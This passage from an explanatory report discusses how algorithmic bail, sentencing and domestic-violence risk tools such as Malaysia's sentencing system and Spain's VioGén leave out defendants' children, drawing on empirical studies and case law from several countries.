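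Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. Automating only their lowest-risk and highest-risk decisions did at least as well as leaving the judges in charge. Automating all their decisions could reduce social welfare by up to 25% in the worst case, depending on the weight given to detention. This measure of social welfare combines only the rate of missed court dates among released defendants and the share of defendants in jail, so it too leaves out defendants' families.

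### When is overriding a score a mistake?

Judges usually see a tool's advice and can reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode its recommendation in about 18% of cases.

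Angelova and colleagues compared the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Matching the release rates keeps a judge from doing badly merely for being more lenient than the tool's designers. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

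Comparing judges at the same release rate does not account for a judge who is lenient towards particular people for reasons other than risk. Suppose 100 defendants care for children and each have a 0.30 chance of missing court, while another 100 care for nobody and each have a 0.28 chance. Neither group endangers anyone. A judge predicts these risks perfectly, releases the carers for their children's sake and jails the others. An algorithm that must also release 100 people would release the other group instead. As in the earlier bail example, a missed date counts as a loss of 10 and detention as a loss of 2.5, and jailing a carer adds a loss of 1 for the children.

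| Who goes home | Missed dates | Total cost, ignoring the children | Total cost, counting the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 carers (judge) | 30 | 550 | 550 |
| The 100 others (algorithm) | 28 | 530 | 630 |

If only missed court dates count, the judge has made a mistake, because two more people miss court than under the algorithm. But the judge's decisions cost 80 less than the algorithm's when the effects on the children are included. The judge and the algorithm both predicted the risks correctly, but which made the better choice depends on what the comparison includes.

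Angelova and colleagues considered whether judges had other aims, and mentioned family status as an example. They repeated their analysis for groups that differed by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. None of these comparisons separated carers from other defendants. Angelova and colleagues also accepted that a judge with other aims could fall short of the legal standard for reasons other than prediction errors.

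Concern for children, however, probably explains little of the gap in this city. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn who depended on a defendant. Roughly half of their overrides were also harsher than the recommendation, which a wish to keep parents at home cannot explain. But the short procedure also left little chance for anyone to raise a child's interests.

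### Does it matter if the law allows only risk to count?

Angelova and colleagues can reply that they measured the right thing. Bail law in the city they studied lets judges consider a defendant's circumstances only if they are relevant to the risk of misconduct, and officials explicitly told judges not to pursue other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about New York. Under such rules, a judge who releases a riskier defendant for a child's sake has used a reason the law excludes, so it is fair to count the release as an error.

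This is a good answer to whether judges follow such a law, but it applies less clearly in Maine, where judges must consider caregiving.

Bail law does not tell judges to consider defendants' children, but that is a weaker reason to leave children out when researchers estimate the benefits to society. Angelova and colleagues calculated that if the court released everyone, about 14.7% would miss court or be arrested again, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges actually released. They estimated that releasing the roughly 1,950 additional people a year would produce about $58 million in recovered earnings and government benefits. Bail law does not tell judges to raise defendants' earnings either, so if researchers count that money, the law gives them no reason to leave out what children gain when their parents stay at home. Including those gains would strengthen the case for releasing more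 people.

### Recommendations and predictions

A tool's recommendation can also affect whether judges act on concerns that the tool leaves out. Most studies cannot separate this effect from the prediction's effect, because courts tend to introduce predictions and recommendations together.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines a case in which the effect of recommendations could be separated from the effect of predictions. Judges in Kentucky already received each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, they also began receiving a recommendation not to set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. They received no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the predictions stayed the same.

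Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants covered by the recommendation and for those above the cut-off. Albright also compared only defendants close to the cut-off, subtracting the differences that existed there before June 2011. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. In another version of the abstract, Albright puts the increase for defendants near the cut-off at 30–40%. Both are large effects for advice that gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk.

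Albright suggests that recommendations change how much blame a judge can expect. If a defendant commits a violent crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, and some of the blame falls on the legislature that designed it. A judge who departed from the recommendation would be blamed more. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not measure blame directly.

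This could make a recommendation to detain hard to resist for a judge who wants to weigh something else, such as a defendant's children. In the bail example, where the mother poses no danger to anyone, releasing her means an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while jailing her means a loss of 3.5 once the children's loss is counted. Suppose the tool recommends detention, and a missed date would then bring the judge extra blame worth 2. For the judge, the expected loss from release rises to 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so the judge jails her, even though her risk and the children's loss have not changed. The judge is unlikely to face similar blame for the harm to the children, because the court may never hear about it.

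Kentucky provides only indirect evidence for this, because all its recommendations favoured leniency. A recommendation to release could help the children even if the judge never thinks about them. Black defendants also gained less from the recommendations than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations.

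The Kentucky result gives another reason to doubt the Philadelphia check. Philadelphia judges may have followed the guidelines partly because doing so protected them from blame. If so, their compliance is even weaker evidence of whether they cared about families. A court that wants judges to consider a defendant's children could show judges the score without a recommendation, as Kentucky did before June 2011, though the judges would still need some way to find out about the children.

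## What happens to a defendant's family, and may a court count it?

In the bail example, we assumed that jailing a mother harms her children. Economists who studied prisoners' children found harm in Sweden, benefits in Ohio and Colombia, and no clear effect in Norway or Finland. Courts must sentence parents despite this uncertainty, and several legal systems have rules about considering a defendant's children in sentencing. Judges in Malaysia can consult a sentencing tool whose published inputs do not include information about the defendant's children.

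### How a judge-assignment study works

Children with a parent in prison do worse than other children on many measures, but a simple comparison doesn't prove that prison is the cause. *The Intergenerational Effects of Parental Incarceration* (Grönqvist, Niknami and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of these children already lived in unstable homes or high-crime neighbourhoods. If the parent was abusive or negligent, the child's home might even improve after the parent left.

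To estimate how a parent's imprisonment affects children, a judge-assignment study uses the chance allocation of cases to strict or lenient judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with New York bail cases. In Sweden, a computer program assigned nearly all criminal cases to judges at random, within categories such as age group and type of crime. If the children of defendants assigned to strict judges later turn out differently from the children of those assigned to lenient judges, the likely reason is that the strict judges sent more parents to prison.

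The researchers first measure each judge's strictness from the other cases that the judge decided that year, leaving out the defendant's own. They check that strictness is unrelated to the features of the cases and families. Then they compare the children and scale up the difference:

effect of prison = difference in children's outcomes / difference in the share of parents imprisoned

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient judge imprisons 30 of every 100 parents and a strict judge imprisons 40. Each parent has one child. Of the 100 children in the lenient judge's cases, 20 later get a criminal conviction, compared with 21 of the 100 in the strict judge's cases. The extra conviction must come from the ten families in which the parent's imprisonment depended on the judge, so prison raised the risk for those children by 10 percentage points.

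The calculation assumes that the judge affects the child only through the prison decision. That is plausible in Sweden, where judges can usually impose only one kind of punishment and guidelines largely fix the length of a prison sentence. The calculation also assumes that the strict judge would imprison everyone the lenient judge would, and some others. That second assumption could be wrong if one judge is harsher on drug offences and the other on violence.

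### Opposite results in Ohio and Sweden

In *The Effects of Parental and Sibling Incarceration*, Norris, Pecenco and Weaver (2021) used 30 years of Ohio records and found that a parent's incarceration reduced the child's own chance of incarceration by 4.9 percentage points, and that the children lived in better neighbourhoods as adults. The estimates for school performance and teenage parenthood were imprecise but ruled out large effects in either direction. A sibling's incarceration reduced children's criminal activity by a similar amount.

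In Sweden, Grönqvist and colleagues found the reverse. A parent's imprisonment raised teenage convictions by 8.8 percentage points and lowered high school graduation by 14.1 points and employment at age 25 by 24.6 points. The harm was greater if the convicted parent was the mother. It was concentrated in families where the other parent was disadvantaged, for example by a low income or a drug problem, which suggests that prison hurts children partly by putting more strain on whoever is left to look after them.

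Both studies measured whether courts charged the children with crimes as juveniles, though most of their other measures differed. Sending a parent to prison lowered the probability of a charge by 6.4 percentage points in Ohio and raised it by 5.4 points in an earlier version of the Swedish study. The difference of 11.8 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

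Norris, Pecenco and Weaver, in *Online Appendix for The Effects of Parental and Sibling Incarceration*, offer some reasons for the difference between the Ohio and Swedish results, which they call speculative. One is that the parents faced different charges. Among parents whose imprisonment depended on the judge, 15.4% in Ohio faced a violent charge and 34.1% a drug charge, compared with 5.3% and 11.1% in Sweden. Losing a parent who is more deeply involved in crime may do a child more good, or less harm.

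Prison may also have affected parents differently in Ohio and Sweden. In Ohio, it reduced their later crime, and there was no sign that their families faced more evictions or moved to poorer areas. In Sweden, it roughly halved the parent's earnings without reducing crime. The contrast is stronger in the 2024 version of the Swedish study, which found that prison made parents more likely to return to prison within six years.

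Lastly, American punishment is harsher, so it may frighten more prisoners' children away from crime. If that explains part of the Ohio result, the fall in the children's own incarceration is a doubtful measure of their welfare. A child who avoids crime out of fear of prison benefits from staying out of trouble, but may also have been miserable for a few years.

The other Nordic studies leave the effect on children largely unresolved. A judge-assignment study in Norway estimated the effect on children's crime at minus 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.6, so the true effect could plausibly be a large fall or a large rise. Norris and colleagues describe that estimate as similar to theirs, while Grönqvist and colleagues describe the Norwegian effects as similar in size to their own. A Finnish study found that prison worsened fathers' job prospects, but its estimates for children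 were also too imprecise to settle the question. A Danish study, using a reform that made prison less likely for some crimes, found that a parent's imprisonment increased criminal behaviour among boys but not girls.

### Longer schooling in Colombia

*Parental Incarceration and Children's Educational Attainment* (Arteaga, 2021) linked the criminal records of about 90,000 convicted low-income parents in Colombia to their children's school records. When parents were borderline cases for prison, incarceration increased their children's schooling by 0.78 years, or about 10% of the 7.7-year average.

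The same Colombian judge decides whether to convict and whether to imprison. A judge who is strict about one may be strict about the other, and a conviction might affect a family even without a prison sentence. Arteaga therefore modelled the two decisions separately and compared the effect of prison with that of conviction alone. The benefit was larger for children whose parents went to prison even under lenient judges. Those parents had probably given the judge more reason for concern, in ways the data did not record.

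Arteaga suggests that the result differs from those in richer countries because Colombia has higher crime rates, the study covers only parents who lived with their children, and prison sentences are much longer. Colombian sentences average 4.4 years, compared with 2.9 years in the United States and three months in Sweden. Norris and colleagues add that a family may adapt during a long absence but cannot during a short one.

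The children got more schooling, but they may have been worse off in other ways. In a smaller, non-random group of families, Arteaga found that imprisonment was associated with a lower household income score and with more people living with grandparents. Children could visit a parent in prison once a month.

### Effects on other people's children

Court decisions affect others besides the defendant's children. In *Community Impacts of Mass Incarceration*, Gupta, Hansman and Riehl (2023) matched the addresses of defendants and school pupils across North Carolina. They looked at what happened to all local pupils when judges joined or left a county's courts, rather than comparing families who happened to get a strict or a lenient judge.

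When the judges in a county became stricter by one standard deviation, incarceration rose by 15–20%. Average test scores fell by 2.5–3.5% of a standard deviation in maths and 1.5–2.0% in English. A fall of 3% of a standard deviation would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 49th, which is tiny for one child but adds up across a county. The effects grew over at least three years and were sizeable even among pupils whose households had no contact with the criminal courts.

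Classroom disruption explains part of this. After a member of their household went to prison, pupils spent 15% more days suspended from school, and their scores fell by 1.0–1.5% of a standard deviation. Other pupils in the same school and year lost about 0.4% in maths and 0.3% in English. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this disruption accounts for only 6–9% of the overall relationship between incarceration and test scores. Most of the effect therefore remains unexplained, which is a reason for some caution about its size.

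The North Carolina and Ohio results can both be right. Gupta and colleagues also estimated effects on crime among the directly affected children, and their estimates were consistent with Ohio's. A child can do worse at school after a parent goes to prison and still be less likely to go to prison later. The North Carolina defendants also included siblings, grandparents and other relatives, not just parents, and their absence may affect a child differently from a parent's.

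The turnover study is the better guide to what a tool might do, because a program that made every judge in a county somewhat stricter would affect whole classrooms, as the arrival of a strict judge does. A study that compares one defendant's children with another's can miss this effect, because the two groups of children may be in the same classes.

### Borderline cases, and a sign that can change

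All these estimates come from borderline cases. In the invented example, 30 of every 100 parents would go to prison under either judge and 60 would stay out under either. The calculation uses only the other ten, so it cannot measure how prison affects the children of a murderer or a shoplifter whom every judge would treat the same way. The turnover study measures the effect on all pupils, but the change it studies also comes from defendants whom only some judges would imprison.

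If a tool only made judges agree with each other, it would mostly affect the kind of case these studies cover. If it moved the threshold for prison to a level few judges had used before, it would affect families that none of them covers. The studies also concern prison or jail as a punishment. A few weeks in jail before trial might do less harm because it is short, or more because nobody has had time to arrange care.

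A tool that leaves out a defendant's family can be too lenient as well as too harsh. In the bail example, a tool that leaves out the children puts the loss from detention at 2.5 and recommends detention above a risk of 0.25. Counting a loss of 1 for the children raised the total to 3.5. If their mother's absence would instead benefit them by 1, the total would be 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and detention would be worthwhile above a risk of 0.15. The tool would still use 0.25, so it would release a mother with a risk of 0.2 even though detaining her would be worthwhile.

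The average may be of little use for a particular family. The Swedish results depended on how well the remaining parent was coping. Who cares for the children also depends on which parent is imprisoned. In a survey of Ohio prisoners that Norris and colleagues analysed, 90.7% of fathers said their children were living with the mother, while 36.3% of mothers said theirs were living with the father. About 12% of the mothers had a child in state care, compared with under 1% of the fathers, though only 136 mothers took part. A tool that gave "has children" one fixed weight would not account for these differences, which a judge could learn about by asking who is at home.

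### What the law tells judges who sentence parents

South African courts have had a duty to ask what a sentence would do to a defendant's children since 2007, when the Constitutional Court decided *S v M*. M, a single mother of three boys, had repeatedly committed fraud. The constitution makes a child's best interests "of paramount importance" in every matter concerning the child, and the court held that this covers the sentencing of a child's primary caregiver. The primary caregiver is the person the child lives with, who does everyday tasks such as providing meals and making sure the child goes to school.

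Under *S v M*, if there are signs that a defendant may be a primary caregiver, the sentencing court must find out whether they are. If it is considering prison, it must also find out how that would affect the children. It then weighs the crime, the offender and the interests of society in the usual way. If only prison is suitable, the court must consider whether it needs to take steps to ensure the children are cared for. If several sentences would be suitable, the children's interests are an important guide in choosing among them.

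The court suspended the rest of M's prison term, placed her under correctional supervision and ordered her to repay the people she had defrauded. A minority of the judges accepted the same test but would still have sent her to prison. The duty to investigate and weigh the children's interests therefore doesn't guarantee a parent's freedom.

In England and Wales, the Court of Appeal reached a similar position in *R v Petherick* (2012), the case of a single mother who had caused a death by dangerous driving. The court relied on the right to respect for family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. That right belongs to the child as well as the parent, so a prison sentence must be proportionate to the harm it does to both. In a borderline case, the effect on an innocent child can be enough to avoid a prison sentence. This is less likely for more serious offences, but the effect on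 the child may still justify a shorter term. Petherick got a shorter sentence but still went to prison.

The Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines for English and Welsh courts, lists being the sole or primary carer for dependent relatives as a mitigating factor. If the choice between prison and a lesser sentence is borderline, the court should not impose a prison sentence where the effect on dependants would make it disproportionate. The court should have all the relevant information about dependent children before it decides. If it has to impose an immediate prison sentence, it must consider whether proper arrangements exist for their care, and adjourn if necessary.

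American federal law has given judges much less room to consider a defendant's family. Under section 5H1.6 of the federal sentencing guidelines, family ties and responsibilities were "not ordinarily relevant" to whether a judge should depart from the recommended range. The section made an exception for the loss of essential care or financial support, but only if the loss was substantial, direct and specific, and went beyond what a prisoner's family ordinarily suffers. The departure also had to address the loss, with no other effective remedy reasonably available. A judge who followed the section would therefore not depart from the range because of the ordinary distress of a prisoner's child.

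The US Sentencing Commission deleted section 5H1.6, along with most other rules about departures, in amendments that took effect on 1 November 2025. The Commission said that judges could rely on the same facts as before, now under the general sentencing statute, which requires them to consider the defendant's "history and characteristics". The deletion does not oblige judges to consider children. The guidelines had already been advisory since 2005. Under a separate statute, the guidelines should still reflect that it is generally inappropriate to consider family ties when recommending prison.

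South African and English courts must consider a dependent child's welfare, one of the three kinds of interest described earlier, and American federal judges may weigh it. If a South African or English judge never asks about a defendant's children despite signs that they exist, an appeal may succeed. That risk is usually much lower in an American federal court, unless the defence has raised the point.

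In all three systems, the law treats a dependent child mainly as a reason for leniency. The Ohio result does not entitle a criminal court to imprison a mother because her children might do better without her. If she is a danger to them, the criminal court can deal with any offence she has committed against them, and child protection law covers where they live.

### The Malaysian sentencing tool

Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a sentencing tool in February 2020, at first for drug possession and rape. Sarawak Information Systems developed it with the judiciary to recommend sentences based on past cases. In July 2021, the Federal Court's registry announced a phased introduction of a similar system in the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia.

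Published accounts of the tool's inputs differ. *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022) relies on the magistrate's written judgment in the first case, Denis Modili's. Two news reports on the hearing, New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) and SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Used Artificial Intelligence To Sentence 2 Drug Offenders*, give other lists. For *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, Liew interviewed the Chief Judge of the two states. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) covers the system in Peninsular Malaysia.

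| Account | Inputs it lists |
|---|---|
| Daud | Weight of the drug, age, job history |
| New Straits Times | Charge, age, employment, "socio-economic data" |
| SAYS | Occupation, marital status, age, previous convictions, weight of the drug |
| Liew | Employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender, past acquittals |
| Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice | Age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record, quantity of the drug |

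None of the lists includes children or other dependants. The phrase "socio-economic data" could cover them, but nobody has published a definition. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, a commentary on the Modili judgment, Khong and Ho (2022) had to hypothesise about the system's basic components. The developer removed race from the algorithm to reduce bias, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation (2022), so it had considered which personal facts the tool should use.

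Marital status is a poor substitute for information about dependants. Modili was a father of seven, and a tool that recorded only whether he was married could not distinguish him from a man with no children. Such a tool could even favour the wrong people. Suppose, using invented figures, that past judges gave 10 months to people without children and 8 months to parents, and that 70% of married defendants and 20% of unmarried ones were parents. A tool based on the average sentence for each group would recommend 8.6 months for anyone married and 9.6 for anyone unmarried. A childless husband would get 1.4 months of the 2-month reduction that judges had meant for parents, while a single mother, whose children may have nobody else, would get only 0.4. The same thing can happen whenever a tool is trained on past sentences without the fact that explained them.

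A tool trained on past cases can also reproduce outdated law. The Malaysian system was trained on cases decided between 2014 and 2019. If an American developer trained a similar system on federal sentences from those years, its recommendations would reflect a policy on family ties that the Commission has since deleted.

Modili had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. His lawyer objected that the tool breached the constitutional rights to liberty and equality, and feared that it would influence the magistrate even though she could ignore it. In mitigation, he pointed to the tiny amount of the drug and asked for less than five months, according to Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020), which does not mention the children. The tool recommended 10 months. The magistrate imposed 12, partly because drug cases were so common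 in the area, and let the term run alongside an eight-month sentence Modili was already serving. On appeal, the High Court cut the 12 months to six without addressing the constitutional objection. It gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether his children made any difference.

The tool attached a figure of 54.31% to its recommendation. Daud explains that the tool recommends a fine or imprisonment as a percentage, and that the higher percentage guides the judge. If so, the tool only narrowly favoured prison for Modili, and English guidance gives dependants the most weight in such borderline cases. But Khong and Ho treat the meaning of the percentage as an open question.

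Judges often depart from the tool's recommendation. In 2020, the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, studied cases in Sabah and Sarawak and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them, according to MalaysiaNow (2022). In a later assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the magistrate imposed 1,800. The Chief Judge told Liew that judges can depart from the recommendation because the inputs may miss what is unique to a case.

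That freedom would also let a judge comply with a rule like the one in *S v M*, but the judge would have to ask about the children separately, because nothing in the tool would prompt the question. A tool that shows a range of sentences, like the one in Peninsular Malaysia, fits such a rule better than one that shows a single figure, because the judge could consider the children's interests when choosing within the range. But the range would still come from past sentences that the tool had sorted without information about which defendants had children.

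Defendants also hear the recommendation before the court decides, and may then change their plea. The then Chief Judge, David Wong, described this as an advantage because it lets the accused make an informed decision. But the information may be incomplete for a parent. A parent who hears "10 months" cannot tell from it that the figure leaves out their children, or that their lawyer could still ask the court to consider them.

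It is uncertain whether a Malaysian judge makes a legal error by ignoring a defendant's children. Malaysia has joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes children's best interests a primary consideration in court decisions that concern them. But treaties do not bind Malaysian courts directly unless Parliament puts them into domestic law, so a defendant there has a weaker argument than M had under South Africa's constitution.

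The appeals over the tool have not settled whether a court may count what happens to a defendant's family. In 2025, the High Court in Sandakan heard the case of Sukerdi bin Damit, who had received the recommended 10 months for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine and argued that this was excessive. The court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and taken into account "all relevant considerations". Malaysian sentencing law determines whether those considerations include a defendant's children, and someone in the courtroom would have to tell the judge about the children.

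## What happens when a risk score is built around one victim and others are in danger?

Some tools estimate the danger to a victim rather than the chance that a defendant will miss court. In the bail example, a judge might receive a score for the danger to the neighbour, whom the mother allegedly threatened with a gun. That score would not cover the nine-year-old who is afraid of the mother. Spain has used such a system since 2007. It estimates how likely a man who has abused a woman is to attack her again, but some of these men also attack children.

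### How VioGén scores a woman's risk

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for tracking cases of violence by men against current or former female partners. When a woman reports such violence, a police officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and fills in a form. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022), which was done without access to the system's data, reports that the 2019 form has 35 indicators, such as threats or the use of a weapon, and that the officer marks each one as present or absent.

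Each indicator has a weight, and the software adds up the weights of those that are present. In the previous version of the form, a total of up to about 9.4 meant "unappreciated" risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and any higher total meant extreme risk. Suppose, with invented weights, that a woman's answers add up to 20, which is low. If the officer then learns that the man has threatened suicide, and that indicator adds 3, her total rises to 23, which is medium.

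To build and test that version, the designers followed 3,907 women who reported violence in autumn 2015 and checked which of them had reported more by the end of April 2016. They chose the lowest cut-off so that the system would miss few women who were in danger. They also wanted most serious cases to score above medium, and the number of cases at each level to match the resources available for protection.

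The risk level determines what the police do. Women with low scores mainly get follow-up calls, while those with higher scores may get patrols near their homes and, at the extreme level, round-the-clock protection. Police reassess extreme cases within 72 hours but low-risk cases only every 60 days. In 2021, about 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels.

Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it, and they leave it unchanged about 95% of the time. Eticas took that figure from a 2014 thesis, and Spanish officials gave the New York Times a similar one for a 2024 investigation, which The Star reprinted. Sanz Gallardo, in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues that the first value officers see anchors their judgement, so a suggestion becomes a decision in practice. This is plausible, but the 95% figure is weak evidence for it because it includes some officers who thought the level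 was too high but couldn't lower it.

Judges may also use the score when deciding on restraining orders. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her and threw a kitchen ladle that hit their three-year-old. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day, a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her in front of their children. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

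### How children entered the system

Each VioGén case links one woman to one man. If two men abuse the same woman, she has two cases, and a man who abuses two women also has two. The woman's children are not the subject of a case. As with a bail tool, adding a question about children to the form would not change what the score measures.

In 2019, the ministry added two categories for cases that involve minors, "children in a situation of vulnerability" and "children in a situation of risk". These categories are less detailed than the mother's five-level score, but if a case falls into either, the system attaches a notice to the police assessment. The notice alerts judges and prosecutors to the case and recommends a further assessment by experts. Eticas counted 7,008 active cases with vulnerable children and 2,376 with children at risk between 2019 and 2021.

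The 2019 update also added a scale for the risk that the man will kill the woman. According to Eticas, none of its 13 indicators records whether she has children. In the developers' own study, the scale flagged 84% of the cases that ended in homicide, but also 40% of the others. The ministry reports that about 30 of every 100,000 women who reported violence were later killed by a partner. At these rates, the scale would flag about 25 of those 30 women, along with nearly 40,000 who are not killed. A similar scale for children would probably produce even more false alarms for each correct one, because such men kill far fewer children than women.

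The ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2 in January 2025. The new software no longer rates any woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). VioGén 2 also has new indicators and draws on more databases, including those of the prison and court systems. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy says the accompanying police rules, called Protocol 2025, have a section on protecting children who live in the home.

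Figures for the region of Navarre, which the Ministry of Territorial Policy published with this description, show why a separate category for children matters. On 7 February 2025, Navarre had 1,956 active cases. Minors were at risk in 118 of them and, by another count, in a vulnerable situation in 319. Only 29 women were at the high risk level and none were at the extreme one. So in at least 89 of the 118 cases with minors at risk, the woman's own level was medium or lower, and a judge who saw only that level could easily have overlooked the children.

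The Spanish Ministry of the Interior now says that VioGén assesses the risk of violence against "victims and their children". But in its fuller explanation, the ministry says the system estimates whether the woman will be assaulted again, and the resulting risk level determines the protection for her and, "where appropriate", for her children. If so, the children's protection still depends partly on their mother's score. An officer worried about a child could raise the mother's level, but more patrols near her home would not protect a child who is at school or visiting the father.

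### What the homicide figures can and cannot show

Current or former partners have killed 990 women in Spain since 2007, and VioGén had assessed at least 247 of them, according to the New York Times investigation. The others had no score because nobody had reported violence against them. The ministry refused to disclose the scores of the 247, so the Times used reports from a Spanish judicial agency, which included scores for 98 of them. VioGén had rated 55 of those 98 women, or 56%, at negligible or low risk.

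The judicial reports covered 98 of the 247 women, and the scores of the other 149 are not public. Some later texts, including Sanz Gallardo's, wrongly give the figure as 55 of 247, or 22%, instead of 55 of 98. That would imply that the other 192 women had scored medium or higher.

The scores may still be useful despite the 56%. About 83% of active cases were at the lowest levels when the Times investigated, so women at those levels made up a smaller share of the deaths than of the cases. The ministry also objects that some men killed more than a year after the first assessment, and that other killers were not the partner the police had assessed. These are good reasons not to treat all 55 scores as errors, but they also give judges reason to check how old a score is and which man it concerns.

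Eticas investigated whether VioGén treats mothers differently from other women. It examined the cases of 126 women killed by their partners between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report. Of those with children, 48% had received a protection order, compared with 29% of those without. Eticas concluded that VioGén systematically gave childless women lower risk scores.

The data don't support this conclusion, because they record whether a judge gave a woman a protection order, not how VioGén scored her. Only 21 of the women had no children, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Eticas' figures also imply that 44% of women with a child under 18 had an order, compared with 56% of women whose children were all adults, which would be odd if judges were mainly trying to protect young children. Eticas acknowledges that its data reflect the whole process, including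 the judge's decision. It had asked the ministry for the original records but didn't get them.

In Spain, 68 minors were killed by their father or by their mother's partner or former partner between 2013 and 31 May 2026, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica de medidas en materia de violencia vicaria* (2026), a government bill before the lower house of parliament. RTVE's *Aprobada la ley de violencia vicaria que suspende la patria potestad* (2026) reports that three of the deaths were in 2026. Neither count shows how VioGén had scored the mothers, or whether it had put the children in a risk category.

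In 2021, a man in northern Spain killed his former girlfriend, Eva Jaular, and their 11-month-old daughter after VioGén had rated Jaular's risk as low. Researchers can't estimate from this one case how often the system misses children in danger. They would need the mother's risk level and the child's category for every case with children, including the great majority in which no child died.

### Must a judge assess the danger before allowing visits?

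An order that protects a mother can put her children in more danger. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén. Some had delayed going to the police because they were afraid to leave the children alone with the father. A restraining order would keep the parents apart, so the mother could not be there when he saw the children.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman has a 10% chance of being attacked again while she lives with the man who attacked her, and her child has a 2% chance of being attacked. An order keeps him away from her but lets him see the child alone. Her risk falls to 3%, while the child's rises to 4%. A system that measures only her risk would count the order as a success and might reduce police checks even though the child's risk had doubled.

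In February 2025, every group in Spain's Congress except the right-wing party Vox agreed on measures against what Spanish officials call vicarious violence, in which a man harms children or other people close to a woman in order to hurt her. Men killed nine children this way in 2024, according to *Judge to Assess Risk of Abuser Attacking Children Before Allowing Visits* (Torices, 2025). Under the agreement, before deciding whether a father accused of gender violence may visit his children, a judge would have to request a professional assessment of the risk that he would harm them. The requirement would apply only if the parents disagree about visits and the woman asks for the assessment.

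These conditions can fail to protect a child, because a frightened mother may agree to visits or never ask for an assessment. The child's safety would then depend on what the mother felt able to say. The VioGén interview has the same weakness. One woman told the Times that she had repeatedly received low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything.

The agreement is a political mandate for reform, so it does not bind judges. The government's bill on vicarious violence includes measures from the agreement but was not yet law at the end of September 2026. The cabinet approved a first draft in September 2025. In February 2026, the Ministry of Youth and Children withdrew its support, partly because of the rules on visits, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba mañana en segunda vuelta la ley* (2026). The cabinet sent a revised bill to Congress in July.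 On 30 September, Congress was debating a motion by Vox to reject the bill, and the other groups opposed the motion, according to Europa Press' *Gobierno y PP descalifican la enmienda de totalidad de Vox* (2026).

Under the bill, judges would have to hear a child of any age or maturity before deciding on custody or visits. A judge could skip this only if hearing the child was impossible or against the child's interests, and would have to give reasons. Someone the child trusts could then pass on the child's views. infoLibre's *El Gobierno aprueba la ley que suspende la patria potestad* adds that the bill would limit custody and visits while proceedings for gender violence or vicarious violence are pending.

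A hearing would let children speak for themselves, whether or not their mother asks, but it cannot replace a risk assessment. A child may not know how dangerous a parent is, and an 11-month-old cannot say anything. In November 2024, Spain's Ombudsman found that the country lacked specific tools for spotting vicarious violence early, and recommended a dedicated system for detecting it and assessing the risk.

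### What happened in *Kurt v. Austria*?

European human rights law already requires the authorities to consider everyone domestic violence puts in danger. The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), about a boy whose father killed him three days after his mother went to the police.

In 2010, Austrian police barred the father from the family home for two weeks after he beat the mother, and a court later gave him a suspended sentence. On 22 May 2012, the mother filed for divorce and told the police that he had choked and raped her three days earlier. She said that since March he had threatened every day to kill her, to kill the children in front of her, or to hang himself. The police also questioned the son and daughter, who said he often slapped them.

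That day, the police barred the father from the family home and the grandparents' flat. They had no power at the time to bar him from the children's school, though the mother could have asked a civil court to do so. The prosecutor charged him but did not seek his detention. Nobody told the school. On 25 May, he asked the boy's teacher if he could speak to his son alone, and she agreed because she knew nothing of the family's problems. He shot the boy in the school's basement and then killed himself. The boy died two days later. A note showed that the father had planned to kill both children.

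The mother argued that Austria had failed to protect her son's right to life. Under the court's case law, authorities must act if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. In *Kurt*, the court said that authorities must look for such a risk in domestic violence cases by making an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" assessment.

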